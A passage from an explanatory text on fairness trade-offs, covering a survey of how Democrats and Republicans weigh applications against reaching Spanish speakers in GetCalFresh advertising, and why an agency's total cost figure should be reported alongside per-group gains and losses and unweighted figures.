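The 1,532 participants compared six possible budgets, two at a time. In the versions based on real costs, an estimated 26–27% of Democrats and 46–48% of Republicans preferred the budget that produced the most applications. Most people in both parties would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers, though the Republican majority was narrow.

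People's answers depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked them to choose between recruiting one Spanish speaker and recruiting three or six English speakers, most in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues consider the budget comparisons more realistic, because many people chose a mixed budget. Someone who attached a fixed value to each applicant would always choose one of the extremes, as the agency does with fixed weights.

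The two questions also seem to have involved different trade-offs. Moving from all-English to all-Spanish advertising loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, or about three lost for each one gained. The direct question in that version of the survey used a ratio of six to one, which may explain some of the difference.

Surveys also leave open whose preferences should count. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not offer the survey in Spanish or specifically target people who receive food assistance. GetCalFresh nevertheless adjusted its advertising budget after the study to roughly match the 23% benchmark.

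### Who bears the cost

A single money figure can hide who loses and who gains. The agency's €6,000 is the difference between €18,000 of benefit lost in group A and €12,000 gained in group B. The price would also be €6,000 if the agency replaced 30 people in group A who score 0.6 with 30 people from the same group who score 0.4, but nobody in group B would benefit.

Bertsimas and colleagues explain that a total is enough when the people who gain can compensate those who lose, since it then makes sense to maximise the total and share it out. They study cases where such payments aren't possible. The agency is in the same position, since nobody compensates the 18 people in need in group A who miss out on training. A report that gives only the total leaves out that loss, which is the most important fact for those 18 people.

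The total belongs beside the figures for each group because the agency needs it to compare the swaps with other uses of its money, such as the 12 extra places that would make up for the six people lost. Those places would shift part of the cost from applicants in group A to the agency's budget.

Welfare weights make the total depend on who benefits, but the weighted total can still hide how benefits are distributed. If benefits in group B count 1.5 times as much as those in group A, the 12 people gained in group B exactly offset the 18 lost in group A, and equal selection rates appear to cost nothing. An agency that uses weights should therefore also publish the unweighted figures for each group, so that anyone who prefers a different weight can redo the calculation.
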